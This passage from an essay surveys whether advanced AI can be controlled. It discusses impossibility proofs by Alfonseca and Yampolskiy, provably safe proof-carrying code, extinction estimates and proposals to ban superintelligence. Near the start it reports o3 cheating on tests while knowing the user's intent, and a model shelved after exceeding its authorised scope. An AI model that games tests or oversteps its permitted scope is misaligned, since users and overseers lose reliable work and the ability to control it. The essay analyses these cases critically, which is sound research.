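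The models that cheated provide more direct evidence for the reply. METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched what the user had intended, and it answered no every time, so it could recognise the user's intention and had still cheated. Its training had probably rewarded passing tests, which would explain the cheating without a secret goal. In the Anthropic experiment, merely telling a model that cheating was allowed changed how it behaved elsewhere. This suggests that a model's understanding of its own actions affects its conduct more than the picture of an indifferent genie implies.

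In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model planned for October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If language models had solved the old problem, a model this capable should have followed its instructions better than its predecessors did, but OpenAI evidently did not find it good enough to release.

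The decision does not settle the dispute, because it is unclear from the reports why the model exceeded its scope. It may have known the limits and ignored them, as one would expect from the reply to Barnett. It may instead have misjudged what vague instructions allowed, which would be a failure of understanding. Developers could tell the two apart by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to mark which actions its instructions permit. If it marks them correctly but still takes forbidden actions, teaching it more about human values will not help.

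## Whether advanced AI can be controlled at all: the impossibility arguments, 2016 to 2026

In 2011, Yampolskiy was still calling for a safety mechanism that would survive endless self-improvement. He later came to believe that no method can keep a superintelligence within its limits. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) pointed out that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before committing resources to it. He could find no such check for the control problem, and he concluded that it has no solution. He wrote that people can hope for safer AI, but never completely safe AI.

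By then another group had a proof that seemed to support him.

### The harm detector

In July 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues posted a short proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running that program would hurt people. A guard equipped with such a program, which they called Harm, could have run the harmless programs and blocked the rest.

The proof relies on Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If somebody claimed to have such a program, called Halts, we could write another, called Contrary, that takes a program's text, uses Halts to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite of the answer. When given its own text, Contrary stops exactly when the answer from Halts is that it will run forever, so Halts is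 wrong about Contrary.

Harm would do what Halts cannot:

1. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful.
2. T cannot hurt anybody while it runs, because it is cut off from the outside world. The new program is therefore harmful exactly if T stops.
3. By judging the new program, Harm would reveal whether T stops.
4. T could be any program, so Harm would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

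For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let T test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an exception. The combined program is harmless if the conjecture is true and harmful if it is false, so Harm would have to settle a question that mathematicians have failed to answer since 1742.

A real guard could refuse to run this program. If it refuses every program that it cannot show to be harmless within an hour, it will block some harmless ones, but it need not let a harmful one through. The theorem rules out only a guard that always answers and never makes either mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues partly acknowledge this in the version they published in 2021. They changed "such containment" to "total containment" in their claim of impossibility, and they allow for approximate solutions with a very small error rate. But they do not distinguish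 false alarms, which make an AI less useful, from missed dangers, which could kill people.

Their guard also has to decide everything before the program starts. Confinement in Yampolskiy's earlier sense, by contrast, blocks every unauthorised message, so it does not have to determine which messages are harmful.

### From any program to a particular one

Alfonseca and colleagues applied the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program. An ordinary phone can also do this, given enough memory, and so can a person with pencil and paper, as they noted by quoting Turing. Their argument therefore applies equally to phones and people. They accepted that everyone uses phones without such a guarantee and that nothing terrible has happened, but doubted that this experience would justify the same confidence in a superintelligent machine. The theorem does not support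 that doubt, though it is reasonable.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives the main reply. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers do not have to judge arbitrary programs. They can write a particular program so that they can check it, and design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. They can also start with components proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, as Diana Gordon did for small agents.

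Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They argued that verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change must take the state of the world as its input. They identified a serious practical difficulty, but this argument is a judgement about how hard it would be to verify such a machine, not part of their proof.

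One of their own examples shows that people can answer particular cases of an undecidable question, though a slightly larger case may be beyond them. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size that do stop. No method finds it for every size. When they wrote, the best known program with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others of that size were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the known program was the busy beaver. For at least one program with six states, whether it stops depends on an unsolved problem in number theory.

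Press coverage of the result claimed much more than the proof showed. The Max Planck Society publicized it under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which presents a limit on one perfect detector as a limit on all control. CSER replied because popular accounts had made careful AI design sound pointless. It added that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

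### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, revised his paper for a journal. He considered only the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and accepted that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. He then distinguished four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!":

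- Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from exercise.

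He argued that none of these can guarantee both safety and human control. An obedient machine will carry out foolish or malicious orders. A machine that always makes the best decisions will look after people but leave them no say, as parents do with babies. The two kinds in between give up some safety for some control.

The conflict is real, because if a passenger orders the car to drive into a crowd, it must either do something terrible or disobey. But people already accept machines that refuse some orders. A lift will not move while its doors are open, and nobody thinks its users have lost control of it, because people chose that rule and can change it. Yampolskiy therefore also needs to claim that no mixture of obedience and refusal would be good enough for a superintelligence. He wrote that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet he ended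 the paper by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that this is much better than doing nothing.

### "Disobey!"

In Yampolskiy's proof that explicit control is impossible, a machine is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He modelled the proof on the sentence "This sentence is false" and on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements.

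Yampolskiy's reasoning is valid if the order given to the car refers to itself, but it shows only that nothing can obey every possible order. That is a much stricter requirement than people usually mean by control. A soldier cannot obey "disobey this order" either, but that does not mean soldiers cannot be controlled. Engineers could program the car to answer a contradictory order with an error message and continue safely.

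Yampolskiy argued against delegated control by criticizing Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. He called present humanity H0 and used H10000000 for the wiser humanity that a machine might extrapolate from it. He argued that a machine serving H10000000 would impose the values of strangers on H0, and that those strangers might even decide that people should stop having children. This is a fair objection to extrapolating very far, and Yudkowsky had a similar worry when he proposed his Last Judge.

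But Yampolskiy also claimed that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because otherwise it would not be useful. Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond shows why this is wrong. An adviser who wanted what Fred wanted, but knew which box held the diamond, would be very useful to him.

### Unpredictable and unexplainable

Yampolskiy gave a short proof that no person can accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could do so could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the machine. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

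The second step is weak, because somebody with the program's text, enough paper and millions of years could work out each decision by hand without being clever. With a realistic time limit the conclusion is plausible, but it concerns only exact prediction, and Yampolskiy agreed that it leaves room for useful statistical forecasts. Control may not require exact prediction. A chess program's designers cannot guess its next move, but they can be sure the move will be legal, because the program chooses from a list of legal moves. The equivalent for a superintelligence would be a guarantee that it never does certain things, and the proof does not show that such a guarantee is impossible.

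Yampolskiy used "unexplainability" to mean that some of a machine's decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. If a large neural network refuses somebody a loan, for example, nobody could follow a complete list of its billions of calculations, and a simple explanation such as "your income is too low" leaves out nearly everything that went into the decision. He also argued that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot fully represent a mind with many more.

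But people can understand a system without representing every state. A hundred different numbers can be arranged in about 9 × 10^157 orders, too many for anyone to examine, yet a proof a few lines long can show that a good sorting program sorts every one of them correctly. Nobody has a similar proof of what a large language model will never do. Yampolskiy's description therefore fits today's AI systems well, although he has not shown that it must fit every future one.

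### Theorems from elsewhere, and a headcount

Much of the 2022 paper lists impossibility results from other fields, mostly by quoting them. Yampolskiy admitted that quoting forced him to cherry-pick. One result, about fairness, is that if two groups repay loans at different rates, an imperfect predictor cannot have the same rates of each kind of error for both groups and also ensure that the same share of approved applicants repay in each. This is proven, but it shows that a lender has to choose between kinds of fairness, not that nobody can control the lender's software.

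He also borrowed the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. If ten faults each need a different repair, a mechanic who knows only five of the repairs cannot fix them all. Yampolskiy concluded that people could never match the variety of a superintelligence's behavior. But a single response can sometimes deal with many faults, as when an operator cuts the power. Ashby's law does not show whether a superintelligence would leave the operator able to do so, which is the original control problem.

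Yampolskiy acknowledged that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their result about Harm "only for arbitrary programs", and that safety researchers are right in theory to say that they can design a particular AI instead. He thought this would not help in practice, because safety-minded researchers were unlikely to build the first AGI. He estimated their chances from conference attendance. A leading machine learning conference might attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100, which gave them a 1 per cent chance, or about 9 per cent if they were ten times as productive as other researchers. That left a 91 per cent chance that the first AGI would be, in effect, arbitrary.

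Researchers who attend a different session may still care about safety, and an AI built with little thought for safety is still not a random program. Yampolskiy was more accurate about the outcome than about its cause. Companies that employ many safety researchers now build the most capable systems, but they do so by training networks that nobody can verify.

The rest of Yampolskiy's evidence is opinion, and the opinions conflict. One writer he quoted put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at 80 per cent after allowing for other people's doubts. Another put the chance of solving the problem within 20 years at about 1 per cent. Christiano, whom he also quoted, thought early failures were weak evidence that a problem was impossible, and added that a proof of impossibility could help developers agree not to build dangerous systems. Yampolskiy argued that anyone who calls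 the problem solvable must prove it. But he had claimed to show that no safe design exists, and the lack of a proof that control is possible does not establish that.

One of his general arguments was that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. If so, people would need a controlled superintelligence before they could control their first one.

### Proofs that a simple checker can check

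*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its proposal on the fact that checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take genius. One program that checks proofs in nearly all of mathematics is only 300 lines long. A superintelligence might deceive a person, but it could not get a false theorem past a correct checker, so people could use its work without trusting it.

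Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems should consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a stated requirement. Producing it means discovering how to do the task, stating what the code must and must not do, writing the code and proving that it complies. AI could do most of this, but people would keep control of the requirements and of the program that checks the proofs. The two expected neural networks to discover the methods, which other tools would turn into ordinary code, because the networks themselves looked too messy to verify. Computer chips would run only programs with a valid proof, and machines that make DNA would block unsafe orders in the same way.

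They expected AI to make the proofs practical. If a prover has to choose between two options at each of 40 steps, there are about a trillion possible proofs. If it can split the work into two separate proofs of 20 steps, there are only about two million. AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs since 2023, so this part of the plan now looks more realistic.

Their claim that this is the only path to controllable AGI depends on another theorem of Gödel's, that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the axioms. If no proof of safety exists, they argued, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may find it. The argument works for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely. If the axioms leave something out, the violation may occur only in a situation that fits them but not the real world. For example, it is impossible to prove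 that nobody can enter a locked room if the axioms do not mention the walls, even though the walls are solid.

An incomplete description can also make a dangerous system appear safe. Engineers could prove that the delivery robot never enters a garden on its map, but the proof would not protect a garden missing from the map. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics. That would require a correct description of the robot, its surroundings and whatever people count as harm. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested starting with easier requirements, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials.

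*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends this general approach, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future, and points out that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades. Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, though he broadly favoured using AI to write verified software.

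Omohundro replied to Dickson that AI was bringing both stronger attackers and better mathematical tools, and that people needed to design systems whose safety they could verify. He also admitted that changing to such systems might involve "great hardship and loss of life".

The critics are right about DNA and other cases where nobody can state the requirement or describe the world well enough. The proposal is much more convincing for the computers that AI runs on, where the requirements are clearer. Yampolskiy thought a complete safety proof was impossible, but he agreed with Tegmark and Omohundro that nothing less would be enough. Developers who write safety cases ask instead whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

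### The 99.9 per cent estimate

Yampolskiy collected his claims in a book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). That June he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the chance of AI destroying humanity within a hundred years was about 99.9 per cent. He compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy and no similar law of physics rules out safety.

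Few researchers put the risk nearly as high as Yampolskiy does. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers the risk negligible, while Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as Yampolskiy. None of these estimates comes from a tested model, so they mainly show how much experts disagree.

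Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction over a century is equivalent to a risk of about 6.7 per cent every year. If safety work cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, the risk over the century would be about 9.5 per cent, which is still alarming but far from near-certain extinction. His figure therefore depends on imperfect control staying very bad for decades. Proving that control can never be perfect does not show that it will stay that bad.

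In September 2025, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he said that AGI might arrive by 2027 and leave 99 per cent of people without work within a few years. He recommended that companies build narrow tools for particular problems rather than a general superintelligence. He had made a similar suggestion in 2022, when he hoped that a collection of narrow systems might do much of what an AGI could while being easier to control.

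### Calls not to build it

In 2012 Yampolskiy expected any ban on AGI to fail, partly because a rogue scientist could break it. Ten years later he wanted researchers to consider temporary moratoriums and partial bans, and he now opposes building superintelligence at all. In the 2025 interview he still said that making it illegal would not be enough, because countries have different laws and no fine could deter someone whose machine had already taken over. He hoped instead to convince developers that building it would be bad for them personally. This approach is consistent with his doubts about enforcement, but it requires nearly all developers to believe an argument that most of their colleagues reject.

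Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the same month. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them in detail, that training does not reliably produce the goals developers want, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. Despite the title, they limit their prediction to a machine built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Yampolskiy, who thinks no amount of time would be enough to solve the problem, quotes Yudkowsky in his paper as saying that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years and no penalty for failure.

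They also have a more detailed answer to the problem of the rogue scientist. Training the most capable systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty, backed by force if necessary, that puts large collections of these chips under supervision. This would be easier to enforce than the ban Yampolskiy considered in 2012, because large data centres are harder to hide than individual scientists. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because enforcement would become much harder if someone found a way to train a dangerous system on a few ordinary computers.

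On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, signed it, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how anybody would measure the consensus. Its conditions let people sign whether or not they expect a solution, but if Yampolskiy is right, nobody could meet the scientific condition and the prohibition would be permanent.
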